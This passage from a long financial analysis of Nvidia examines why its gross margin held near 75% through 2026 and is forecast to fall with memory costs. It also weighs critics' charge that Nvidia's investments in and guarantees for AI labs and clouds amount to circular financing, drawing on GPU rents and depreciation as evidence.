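OpenAI mattered much more. In August Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, one and a half times what all of Nvidia's AI cloud partners together expected to have by the end of 2026. At $25 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would be worth $300 billion to Nvidia, or four times its data center revenue in the April quarter. But the commitments run through 2030 and include systems already delivered, so they are a poor guide to one quarter's sales.

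Kress also expected AI laboratories that rely on financial support from Nvidia, some of which it partly owns, to contribute roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year. That share would exceed the 21% from Nvidia's largest direct customer, and it would be spread across many of the clouds and manufacturers that Nvidia counts separately. There is no comparable figure for the April quarter.

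Shared tenants also create a risk of double ordering. A developer that cannot get enough capacity may negotiate with several clouds at once, and each cloud may reserve GPUs in the hope of winning the contract. Nvidia would then receive orders for more GPUs than the developer intends to pay for. This probably did not happen on a large scale by April 2026, because rents for old GPUs were rising and surplus machines would have pushed them down. The risk is still a reason to give rents and signed contracts more weight than the number of customers asking for chips.

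## Why gross margin stood at 75% and why it is now expected to fall

In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia sold $81.6 billion of products that cost it $20.5 billion, for a gross margin of 74.9%, up from 60.5% a year earlier. The margin stayed near 75% through October 2026, but Nvidia expects it to fall to between 71% and 72% in the January 2027 quarter because memory has become much more expensive.

### What the $20.5 billion paid for

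The cost of a processor begins with the silicon wafer. A foundry typically charges for the whole wafer, even if some of the dies on it don't work. A packaging plant then mounts the two Blackwell dies and their stacks of HBM on a shared base, and a fault at this stage can ruin several expensive parts at once. Nvidia also pays for the HBM, circuit boards and other components, and for the labor and overhead of the factories that assemble them.

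Some products fail the last test before shipping, and revenue from the products that pass has to cover this cost, which Nvidia calls "final test yield fallout". Tariffs and shipping add to costs. When Nvidia makes a sale, it also books a warranty provision, an estimate of what repairs and replacements will cost later. The smallest items are intellectual property costs, amortization of technology acquired with other companies, and stock-based pay for manufacturing staff.

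Nvidia gives amounts for only a few of these items. Inventory provisions came to about $1.0 billion after releases, stock-based pay to $68 million and acquisition-related costs to $47 million. The remaining $19.3 billion, about 95% of the total, went mostly to making, testing and delivering the products. Nvidia doesn't say how much of that went to wafers and how much to memory, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much a rise in memory prices costs the company.

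A higher memory price may take a few months to affect the margin, because Nvidia includes a part's cost in the cost of revenue only when it sells the finished product. Until then, the part counts as inventory. Inventory at the end of April was $25.8 billion, equal to about 115 days of product costs.

### The rise from 60.5% to 74.9%

Most of the increase reflects the $4.5 billion H20 charge, which lowered the April 2025 margin and did not recur. Without that charge, the April 2025 margin would have been 70.7%. The charge accounts for about 10.2 points of the 14.4-point increase, leaving 4.2 points.

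The H20 charge was an unusually large inventory provision. Nvidia books a provision as a loss as soon as it expects to sell stock or ordered parts for less than they cost, or not at all. If it later sells those products, the sale raises the margin because it has already recorded their cost. Nvidia calls this a release.

In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia booked $1.1 billion of provisions and released $103 million, which lowered the margin by a net 1.2 points. A year earlier, it booked $5.3 billion and released $436 million, which lowered the margin by a net 11.0 points, or about 0.8 points excluding the H20. Ordinary provisions therefore lowered the margin slightly more in 2026 than in 2025, so other changes must have added about 4.6 points rather than 4.2.

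Those percentage points most likely came from cheaper production of Blackwell. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.6% in the October 2024 quarter, before Blackwell sales became large. The margin fell to 73.0% in the January 2025 quarter, according to Nvidia (2026), and to 70.7%, excluding the H20 charge, in the April 2025 quarter. It then rose for three quarters.

| Quarter | Gross margin | Nvidia's comment |
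|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 74.6% | |
| January 2025 | 73.0% | |
| April 2025 | 60.5%, or 70.7% without the H20 charge | $4.5 billion charge for the H20 |
| July 2025 | 72.4% | |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | Input costs rising, aim to stay in the mid-seventies |
| January 2026 | 75.0% | Lower inventory provisions than a year earlier |
| April 2026 | 74.9% | Blackwell still most of revenue |
| July 2026 | 75.0% | Product mix similar to the previous quarter |
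| October 2026 | 74.8% | |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 71% to 72% | Memory costs, existing orders at old prices |

Gross margin typically falls and recovers in this way when a company introduces a product that is difficult to make. If 60% of the dies on a wafer work at first and 80% work a year later, each working die costs a quarter less, assuming the wafer's price stays the same. Workers at assembly plants also learn to build racks with fewer failures and less rework. In its annual report, Nvidia warns that complex product transitions can reduce yields, cause quality problems and increase inventory provisions. The GB300 kept much of the GB200's design, so manufacturers could use what they had already learned.

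Nvidia does not explain the last four points of the increase. It attributes the annual increase "primarily" to the H20 charge, so the argument that cheaper Blackwell production also contributed is based on timing. In *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, Nvidia credited lower inventory provisions for the two-point increase in the year to January 2026. Lower provisions do not explain the increase in the year to April 2026, because ordinary provisions rose slightly as a share of revenue.

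Changes in what Nvidia sold may explain a little of the rise in gross margin. The H20 made up about 10% of total revenue in the April 2025 quarter. If its margin before the charge was ten points below that of other products, losing those sales raised the company's margin by about one point. The Graphics segment shrank from 10.2% to 8.7% of revenue, which would add less than half a point even if its gross margin were 30 points below the rest of the company's. Lower production costs or higher prices probably account for the remaining three points or so.

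Excluding the H20 charge, Nvidia's cost of revenue grew 59% over the year while revenue grew 85%. Nvidia mostly regained the margin it had lost when it introduced Blackwell, rather than gaining much pricing power. Its April 2026 margin was only 0.3 points above that of October 2024.

### Why the margin stopped rising

Between the January and April 2026 quarters, both revenue and cost of revenue grew about 20%, so the margin barely moved. Nvidia attributed the stable margin to Blackwell still making up most of its revenue. The company had no new processor generation to bring into mass production that quarter, and it had already made most of the easy savings on the current one.

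Higher volume alone does little to raise Nvidia's gross margin, because Nvidia buys its wafers, memory and assembly from other companies, and twice as many racks cost roughly twice as much to make. A company with its own chip factories can spread their fixed cost over more products. Nvidia does spread research and administrative costs over more sales, but these are operating expenses, which gross margin excludes. They fell from 11.5% of revenue in the April 2025 quarter to 9.3% a year later.

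### How Nvidia can charge four times its cost

In an ordinary hardware market, a rival with the same production costs could sell a similar product at half Nvidia's price and still have a 50% gross margin. Nvidia can keep its price because customers cannot easily get enough equivalent systems.

Limited supply helped keep gross margin at 75%. On the August 2026 call, Kress said that customers' forecasts implied 100% growth in the next fiscal year, while supply would allow about 70%. Buyers waiting for GPUs have little chance of negotiating a discount. Makers of competing chips also need advanced wafers and HBM, so they can't quickly make up the shortfall. Nvidia may even be charging less than it could in the short run, since customers wait for systems instead of bidding up prices until demand matches supply.

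Software also makes it expensive to switch from Nvidia. Developers have spent almost two decades writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. A cheaper processor may need new code, more testing and engineers who know how to tune it. Almost any AI model runs on Nvidia's hardware, so an owner who loses one tenant can rent the machine to another. Kress argued that this makes the hardware easier to finance, which especially helps an AI cloud that has to borrow.

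Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, attributes Nvidia's advantage to its systems, software and supply chain, not just its chips, and thinks the company's performance since Huang's resignation supports that view. It is too early to tell whether it does, because the October quarter had already closed when Huang left and Nvidia had planned its next products years in advance.

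Customers compare the cost of producing tokens as well as the price of chips. Huang said in August that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion could be revenue for Nvidia with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The other $20 billion would go to the building, power, cooling and other suppliers' equipment. If a rival gave its processors away, the buyer would still spend that $20 billion. Each token would then cost more than on Nvidia's hardware if the free processors produced less than a third as many tokens. Including electricity would make the comparison even less favorable to the free processors.

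The argument is much weaker when the rival is nearly as good. AMD's processors reached around 90% of Nvidia's throughput in several of the MLPerf tests on models that fit in eight GPUs. If a rival had 90% of Nvidia's output per gigawatt, it could match Nvidia's cost per token by charging $34 billion where Nvidia charges $40 billion, a discount of only 15%. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's equipment costs about $10 billion to produce, and a rival with the same production cost would have a gross margin of 71%. The premium Nvidia can charge over a rival therefore depends heavily on its lead in running the largest models and on the cost of switching software.

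Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt has risen from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Kress justified the increase by saying that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. The two figures probably come from different tests, because a more expensive system with 30 times the output can't cut the cost per token by a factor of 35. Both probably measure very fast responses, where the newer system has its largest advantage. But even if Vera Rubin produced only three times as many tokens per megawatt, hardware cost per token would fall by almost half after the 60% increase in Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt.

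### Competition and customers' bargaining power

A margin of 75% also gives customers a strong reason to design their own chips. About $75 of every $100 they spend on Nvidia hardware is Nvidia's gross profit. A cloud company that designed an equally good processor and had it made at the same cost could keep that money, minus what it spent on research and a design partner.

A hyperscaler that accounted for a fifth of Nvidia's hyperscale revenue in the April 2026 quarter would have contributed about $8.6 billion, on the revised figures. At Nvidia's average margin, about $6.5 billion of that would have been gross profit. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion that quarter on research and development for its whole product range, so copying the entire range would save such a customer almost nothing. But a chip that only runs the customer's own recommendation system or language model needs far less research,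 and it could save a great deal at that volume.

Nvidia acknowledges in its quarterly filing that some customers are developing products for workloads that don't need all the features of its systems, and that competition has already led to lower prices or demand than it expected in some cases. It also warns that rivals could make it harder to obtain foundry capacity and scarce materials. Competition can therefore reduce the margin both by lowering Nvidia's prices and by raising its costs.

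On the August call, the analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing chips even as Nvidia invested in both companies. OpenAI had just claimed that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips do only inference, for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's platform handles every stage from preparing data to running agents and is available in every cloud. He argued that AI companies will want to offer their services around the world, often in data centers they did not build.

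This is a good reason to think these companies will keep buying from Nvidia, but it doesn't show they will keep paying the same prices. A developer could use its own chip for steady, predictable work and rent Nvidia's GPUs for everything else. Simply having the alternative would help its cloud provider bargain.

Customers outside the hyperscalers have less bargaining power than Amazon or Google because most of them do not want to design their own chips. The three largest direct customers may also have less power than their size suggests, since any server maker or distributor among them would be buying on behalf of others.

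Competition has not visibly reduced the margin so far. Several hyperscalers already had their own AI chips during the four quarters when the margin stayed between 74.8% and 75.0%. But chips were scarce in those quarters, and a cloud company could use every chip it designed and every one it could buy. Competition will be a harder test of the margin once supply catches up with demand. On the November call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips. Kress largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

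### Why memory became so expensive

HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and PCs are both made from DRAM chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and a new factory takes years to build. When they devote more production to HBM, less is left for other memory, and prices rise across the market.

The memory shortage affected Nvidia's smaller business, edge computing, before it affected the margin. In its April-quarter results, Nvidia said that high memory and system prices had slowed demand for consumer PCs, which reduced the growth of edge computing sales.

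Kress had first warned about costs the previous November, saying that "input costs are on the rise," according to Motley Fool, and promising to work to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies. Nvidia kept them there for the next four quarters. In May 2026 it forecast another 75% for the July quarter and met that forecast exactly.

Kress gave a much stronger warning on the August call, describing "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would keep rising into the next year. Nvidia lowered its gross margin forecast to 74% for the October quarter and 71% to 72% for the January 2027 quarter. It expected the margin to settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, after price increases took effect in that year's first quarter.

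Kress argued that the memory shortage was partly good news, because the AI construction causing it was also driving Nvidia's growth. That is a fair point about revenue, but the three memory makers are now charging Nvidia a high price for a scarce product it cannot replace, as Nvidia does with its own customers. Some of the profit from AI spending is therefore moving from Nvidia to its suppliers.

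Nvidia has responded by signing multiyear memory agreements, which Tom's Hardware reports were the main reason for the latest increase in its supply commitments. These agreements should make deliveries more certain, but their effect on costs depends on the agreed prices, which Nvidia has not published. If it agreed to fixed prices near the peak and memory prices later fell, it would pay more than its competitors.

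### Why prices will rise later than costs

The margin should fall before it partly recovers because customers placed many of their orders before memory became so expensive. Kress said in November that Nvidia was honoring those orders and absorbing much of the extra cost, and would move to new pricing in the new fiscal year.

At a 75% gross margin, a system that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. At 71.5%, the middle of the January forecast, it would cost $28.50, or 14% more. If memory caused the whole increase, its price would have to rise 42% if it had been a third of the original cost, or 28% if it had been half. The actual calculation is more complicated because Vera Rubin will be a larger share of sales by then, and new products usually cost more to make at first.

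Nvidia could then raise the price by only the extra $3.50. It would still make $75 on each system, but its margin on the new price of $103.50 would be 72.5%, the middle of the forecast for fiscal 2028. The forecast is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing higher costs on to its customers without earning additional profit on them. To return to a 75% margin, Nvidia would have to charge $114.

The actual price increases will probably have to exceed 3.5%, because Kress expects memory to become still more expensive. If the system's cost reached $32, Nvidia would need to charge about $116 to earn a 72.5% margin. Nvidia has not disclosed the size of the increases or which products they will affect. Customers may accept them easily while they are waiting for GPUs, but some of the increases may not last if supply improves faster than expected.

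### The October result and the November forecast

Nvidia reported a GAAP gross margin of 74.8% and a non-GAAP gross margin of 74.9% for the October 2026 quarter, both above its forecast range of 73.5% to 74.5%. The GAAP margin was 0.8 points above the middle of that range, which added about $0.9 billion of gross profit on revenue of $115.8 billion.

The 75% margin is more impressive because Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Blackwell's introduction had lowered Nvidia's margin by almost four points. Vera Rubin was Nvidia's third generation of 72-GPU racks, so suppliers had more experience with the design. Hyperscalers put it into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

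The good margin in the October quarter may partly reflect a delay in costs. Nvidia had $32 billion of inventory at the end of July and probably sold much of it in the October quarter. If it bought the memory in those products before the steepest price increases, more of the expensive memory would reach the cost of revenue in the January quarter. Nvidia did not raise its January forecast after beating the October one, which fits this explanation.

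NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress confirmed in November that the margin would be 71% to 72% in the January quarter, which she called the bottom, and 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. The January forecast assumes no data center compute revenue from China. That should raise the margin slightly, because Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales there had a lower margin than the company average. Those sales were about 2% of October-quarter revenue, so excluding them would add no more than 0.8 points even if their margin was 40 points below the average.

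Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the January quarter, so each point of gross margin is worth $1.3 billion. A fall in margin from 74.8% to 71.5% would cost about $4.3 billion, nearly as much as the H20 charge. Gross profit would still rise from about $86.7 billion to $93.0 billion because revenue is growing, but each additional dollar of revenue would bring in only about 45 cents of gross profit, compared with 75 cents in the April quarter.

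The uncertainty in the revenue forecast affects gross profit more than the uncertainty in the margin forecast. Revenue could be 3% higher or lower than forecast, which would change gross profit by about $2.8 billion. Gross margin could be half a point above or below the forecast 71.5%, which would change gross profit by $0.65 billion.

If Nvidia meets its January forecast and then grows 75% in fiscal 2028, as it now expects, that year's revenue will be about $740 billion. A gross margin of 72.5% instead of 75% would then reduce gross profit by $18.5 billion. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the year from 70% to 75% in November, and those five points of growth would add about $15 billion of gross profit.

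## Nvidia's investments in its customers and the dispute over them

At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia generates far more cash than its operations need, and it invests much of the surplus in businesses that use its hardware. It has also guaranteed some customers' rent and promised to buy computing capacity that others cannot sell. Critics call this circular financing, because money Nvidia invests in customers can come back as revenue.

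### How the money can return

A simple case has four steps:

1. Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer signs a five-year contract to rent computing from a cloud for $2 billion a year.
3. The cloud borrows against that contract and buys $5 billion of Nvidia systems.
4. Nvidia records $5 billion of revenue. The systems cost it $1.25 billion to make, so its gross profit is $3.75 billion.

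Nvidia now has $6.25 billion less cash and owns shares that cost $10 billion. The share purchase does not affect its gross profit, because buying an asset is not an expense. The revenue is genuine, since the cloud provider wanted the systems and paid for them. But the developer can pay all five years of rent from Nvidia's $10 billion without selling anything. If it still has few paying customers after five years, the rent stops, the cloud provider has no reason to order more systems, and Nvidia's shares in the developer lose their value.

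The criticism is therefore mostly about how long the sales will last, because even if Nvidia follows every accounting rule, some of its customers may be unable to afford its products without its financial help.

### The criticism since late 2025

The argument became prominent after September 2025, when Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In its November results, Nvidia (2025) listed that partnership, for at least 10 gigawatts, and a new one with Anthropic, for an initial 1 gigawatt. In an arrangement very close to the four-step case, Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a large Nvidia customer.

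Jim Chanos, an investor who bet against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, objected that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they could order its chips. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that real end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers. He also accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming GPUs last longer than they do. Fortune (2025) described a broader worry among investors that AI services would not earn enough to keep up with data center spending.

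Critics often compared Nvidia with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent young telecoms companies money to buy its products in the late 1990s. Many of those companies failed, and Lucent lost the loans and the customers. Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025, saying that it did not rely on vendor financing to grow and that its customers paid promptly.

The criticism continued into the following August, when Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, described the forecast as an attempt to silence people who warned of a bubble and circular financing. A high forecast cannot answer these critics, because they doubt where the customers' money comes from and would expect strong orders if they were right.

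### What Nvidia had committed by April 2026

In its filing for the April quarter, Nvidia reported investing $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, up from $0.6 billion a year earlier. It said some recipients were AI model makers that "may indirectly purchase or use our products in the cloud". It had committed another $27 billion, subject to conditions, and expected to invest it by January 2027.

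Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of lease payments for partners that rent data center buildings. The partners gave Nvidia warrants (rights to buy their shares at a set price) in exchange, and they placed $712 million in escrow to cover part of Nvidia's losses if they default. The maximum Nvidia could owe falls as the partners pay their rent over five to seven years.

Finally, Nvidia had agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud services over several years, mainly for its own research. Cloud providers can buy Nvidia's systems and rent them back to Nvidia, so this is the most direct way for Nvidia's money to return to it as revenue. But Nvidia expected to pay only $6 billion over the following three quarters, or about $2 billion a quarter, which is less than 3% of the April quarter's data center revenue.

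The $18.6 billion equals 25% of Nvidia's $75.2 billion data center revenue, but that ratio does not measure how much of its own sales Nvidia paid for. Some of the money went to companies that buy few GPUs, and hardly any of it could have paid for systems that Nvidia delivered in the same quarter. AI startups also have other costs. Kress estimated in August that about 70% of venture capital for AI is spent on computing, and perhaps half of the cost of a Blackwell data center goes to Nvidia. At those rates, even if the whole $18.6 billion had gone to model makers, only about $6.5 billion would have come back to Nvidia.

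The ratio can also be too low, because cloud companies borrow. Suppose the model makers spent the same $13 billion on the first year's rent of five-year computing contracts. The contracts would be worth $65 billion, and cloud companies could borrow against them to buy more than $30 billion of Nvidia systems immediately. The same investment could support anything from $6.5 billion to over $30 billion of sales. In a shortage, Nvidia would have sold some of those systems to other customers without the investment.

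A better check uses the money Nvidia had invested before the quarter began. Its holdings in private companies rose from $3.4 billion in January 2025 to $22.3 billion in January 2026, partly because valuations went up. The $18.9 billion increase was under 10% of data center revenue for that year. With the same generous assumptions about borrowing, it could have supported about $33 billion of sales, or 17% of that revenue. Many of these companies were also not AI developers. Nvidia's equity investments therefore probably explain only a small part of the growth up to April 2026, though they matter more for later quarters.

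### How the commitments grew

| | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity holdings | $73.6 billion | $93.9 billion | $109.7 billion |
| Guarantees, maximum | $3.5 billion | $108.5 billion, including August | $118 billion |
| Promises to buy AI clouds' unsold capacity | not yet introduced | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| Cloud services and future data center leases | about $62 billion | $74 billion | $102 billion |

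The October equity figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), which adds $44.2 billion of marketable shares to $65.5 billion of other holdings, mainly in private companies. The April and July figures add the same two balance-sheet lines. They leave out some shares that Nvidia cannot sell for a long time, which Nvidia included in its own July total of $99 billion.

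Nvidia's holdings have tripled from $35.1 billion in January. Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $58 billion of equity investments in the nine months to October, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Higher valuations account for most of the rest of the increase.

Nearly all the growth in guarantees came from one agreement. In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, according to its filing for the July quarter. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build nine data centers there with 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. SoftBank is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it, like Nvidia, has an interest on both sides of the lease.

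Each part of the guarantee takes effect only when a building is ready for service, which should first happen in Nvidia's fiscal 2029. Nvidia's exposure then rises with each new building and falls as OpenAI pays. The guarantee covers defined portions of the rent and power bills and ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts later.

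At $40 billion per gigawatt, filling the campus with Vera Rubin systems once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in revenue, and OpenAI might replace them several times over 20 years. But OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak. Nvidia would then have to cover the rent just as new tenants became hard to find and its own sales fell.

The promises to AI clouds work differently. An AI cloud buys Nvidia systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent some of the capacity, typically for six years, if nobody else does. Suppose Nvidia promises $2 an hour per GPU. If the market rate is $3, the cloud rents the GPU to someone else, and Nvidia pays nothing and may receive a share of the cloud's revenue. If the market rate falls to $1, the cloud leaves the capacity with Nvidia, which pays $2 an hour for capacity worth $1. Nvidia has in effect insured the cloud and its lenders against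 a fall in GPU rents. It warns in the same filing that it may not be able to use or resell everything it has agreed to buy.

In an earlier version of this arrangement, Nvidia helped CoreWeave by agreeing to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032, starting with an order worth $6.3 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). CoreWeave has built up about $35 billion of debt on expensive terms.

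Nvidia also gave some large customers with investment-grade credit ratings more time to pay, between 90 days and a year. Customers owed $63.1 billion at the end of July, equal to 60 days of sales, up from 45 in April. At 45 days, they would have owed about $47.6 billion, so Nvidia was in effect providing $15.5 billion more credit. Cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion in the April quarter to $24.1 billion in the July quarter, partly because of this extra credit and partly because Nvidia had two federal tax payments to make in the July quarter.

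In August Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The partnerships are memorandums of understanding, which Nvidia says may never lead to final agreements. The investors would decide which projects to fund. Nvidia might offer limited "residual-value support" on some projects, which means covering part of the loss if used equipment is worth less than expected.

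Vivek Arya of Bank of America added up Nvidia's commitments on the August call and got about $500 billion. More than half of that was for future supplies that Nvidia needs for its own products, not for financing customers.

By October the guarantees had reached $118 billion, after Nvidia added $9.5 billion of credit support for power and computing systems. Some of this may be for a second, unnamed AI lab, since Kress said in August that Nvidia would support nearly 2 gigawatts for one. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying it has not yet made any payment under its guarantees. This is only mildly reassuring, because the largest guarantee has not begun.

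Kress took a stricter line in November, saying that Nvidia's promises to AI clouds apply only if the cloud finds its own financing and delivers working capacity that Nvidia accepts, and that delays can reduce or cancel the promises. She presented these conditions as a clarification of existing contracts, but Reuters and the Wall Street Journal described the change as a pause on new revenue-sharing deals, according to Observer. Investors seem to have been relieved that the support would continue at all. Shares in Nebius and IREN, two AI clouds, rose more than 10% in overnight trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

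Kress said land, power and buildings would be among the top priorities for future help. Those assets suit a cautious lender better than GPUs because a powered site can hold several generations of hardware.

### Nvidia's reply

Kress answered the charge on the August call, where Nvidia acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing". She said that independent investors and lenders assess every revenue-sharing deal with an AI cloud on its merits, and that Nvidia makes no loans. Nvidia's promise to rent some of the capacity, she added, lets a cloud serve many small customers, where lenders would otherwise insist on one large tenant with a long contract. Nvidia is paid for the hardware and then receives a share of the rent.

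Kress said the AI labs have more demand than they can serve and are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them, which Kress called a small fraction of expected free cash flow over the same period. Nvidia expects these labs to become the largest technology companies in history and expects excellent returns on its shares in them. If one fails, another customer can use the same GPUs. Huang added that the labs sell their tokens at a profit and that more computing would bring them more revenue. He said his only regret was not having invested "more and sooner".

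Outside investors supply most of the money. Kress said venture capital for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026. Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of equity in the six months to July, about a tenth of that amount even if all of it counted as venture capital. A lender who puts up billions has good reason to check whether a project can pay. But a lender with a guarantee from Nvidia is partly checking Nvidia's credit instead of the customer's, so its approval is weaker evidence of demand.

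The statement about loans is correct for the revenue-sharing deals, but it is narrower than it sounds. A customer with a year to pay has effectively received a short-term loan, and a guarantor can lose money much as a lender can. Nvidia's 2025 argument that its customers paid promptly is also weaker now, although the customers with extended terms have strong credit ratings and are unlikely to default.

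The phrase "small fraction" is hard to accept without knowing which period Kress meant. Nvidia's equity purchases over the six months to July equaled about 60% of its $70 billion of free cash flow. The labs received only part of this, but their share could be small only over a much longer period.

Nvidia's most persuasive point is that one customer can take over another's GPUs. This argument works well if a single lab fails because a rival has a better model, since the rival will want the hardware, but it would fail if demand for AI fell in general. In August Nvidia said that a single lab had driven data center construction a year earlier and that several were now growing in parallel. Having several labs protects Nvidia against one lab's mistakes, but not against a loss of confidence among the investors who fund them all.

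### What GPU rents show

GPU rents have risen. If Nvidia had financed more hardware than anyone wanted, clouds would have idle GPUs and rents would fall. In May, Kress reported increases of up to 20%. In November, she said that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals were paying up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

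These figures all come from Nvidia, and "up to twice" describes only the best renewals. But the trend is clearly the opposite of what a glut would produce. Tomasz Tunguz, founder of the venture firm Theory Ventures, told Observer that cloud providers were earning more from these chips than most people would have expected, though "nobody knows how long that pricing power is sustained".

High GPU rents only partly answer the critics, because they show that somebody is paying but not where the money comes from. An AI lab that has just raised $10 billion from investors can bid up rents as easily as one that earned $10 billion from its users. Investors' money, including Nvidia's, is probably one reason rents rose.

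Token prices moved in the opposite direction from GPU rents. Kress said in November that they had fallen nearly 60% since May. A company that rents GPUs must then produce and sell about 2.5 times as many tokens per GPU to bring in the same revenue, and even more if its rent has gone up. This is possible, since the GB300's best six-month gain in the MLPerf tests was slightly more than 2.5 times, though its gains on a dense model were much smaller. Average token prices may also have fallen because users moved to cheaper models. Still, a company with rising rents and falling token prices depends on continual gains in efficiency, and the cloud companies may be doing better than some of the customers who rent from them.

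### How long GPUs keep their value

Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. Suppose a cloud provider buys a system for $100 and earns $30 a year from it after power and other running costs. If it depreciates the system over six years, depreciation is $16.70 a year and it reports an annual profit of $13.30. Over three years, depreciation is $33.30 a year and it reports an annual loss of $3.30. The provider has the same cash either way, but if it reports a profit, it can borrow more easily and buy more GPUs.

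Burry argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were understating depreciation, and he estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies typically spread the cost of servers over five or six years, while Nvidia brought out better chips every year or two.

Nvidia responds that its old GPUs are still in use. On its November 2025 call, management said that its installed GPUs, going back to the 2020 Ampere generation, were fully utilized, according to VectorShift's summary. Rising rental prices for the A100 support this. On this evidence, a six-year life was reasonable for Ampere, and Burry's estimate of two to three years would have been much too short.

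Blackwell may not last as long, because how long owners keep their GPUs depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. A hypothetical one-gigawatt site earns $20 billion a year from its Blackwell systems. If Vera Rubin produced three times as many tokens with the same power, and token prices held, replacing those systems would add $40 billion a year and repay Nvidia's $40 billion price in one year. An owner with limited power and plenty of new chips would therefore discard working GPUs early. In 2026 owners cannot get enough new chips, so they install those they receive in new buildings and keep the old ones running.

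No one can tell from today's high rents how much a Blackwell system will be worth in 2031. If Nvidia's suppliers catch up with demand, rents for older processors could fall quickly even if AI use keeps growing. Nvidia has taken on some of this risk through its six-year promises to AI clouds, and it would take on more by supporting the resale value of used equipment.

### Cash flow and credit

Huang said the AI labs generate "profitable tokens," and Kress said they have outgrown their balance sheets. Both can be true, because a lab can earn a profit on every token it sells and still run out of cash paying for training, research and capacity that it will need later. Huang also said he had heard that investments in AI data centers now pay for themselves in less than a year, but he gave no source and did not say whose revenue the figure was based on.

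OpenAI's commitments to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing show how much the labs' revenue must grow. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the equipment and buildings would cost about $108 billion a year before power and interest, assuming the chips last five years and everything else lasts 20. The actual cost is probably somewhat lower because Blackwell systems are less expensive. OpenAI's revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. The commitments extend through 2030, so OpenAI does not need to cover the full cost yet, but it will depend on investors and lenders until its revenue can cover it.

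The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this dependence in December 2025. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. The committee warned that a fall in asset prices could then cause losses on loans, and that growing links between AI companies added to the risk. The warning covered the whole sector and came before Nvidia signed its largest guarantee. The economist Mohamed El-Erian described Nvidia as "a major AI creditor and investor" after its November 2026 results, Asianet Newsable reported.

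Rating agencies placed CoreWeave's debt below investment grade in 2025, which helps explain why its borrowing is expensive. In its July filing, Nvidia said that AI clouds and model makers currently lack the financing capacity of investment-grade companies. This explains the terms of the Ohio guarantee, since OpenAI's landlord needs Nvidia's credit only until OpenAI's own is good enough.

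## Demand from May to December 2026

Kress and Huang made several forecasts about demand on Nvidia's May call about its April-quarter results. Most of those forecasts can now be checked against two more quarters of sales.

| Forecast in May 2026 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| July quarter revenue of $91 billion, plus or minus 2% | $96.2 billion |
| $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through 2027 | About $440 billion by October 2026 if networking counts |
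| ACIE to grow faster than Hyperscale | From April to October, ACIE grew 48% and Hyperscale 39% |
| Vera Rubin to ship from the October quarter | Shipments began in August and brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter |
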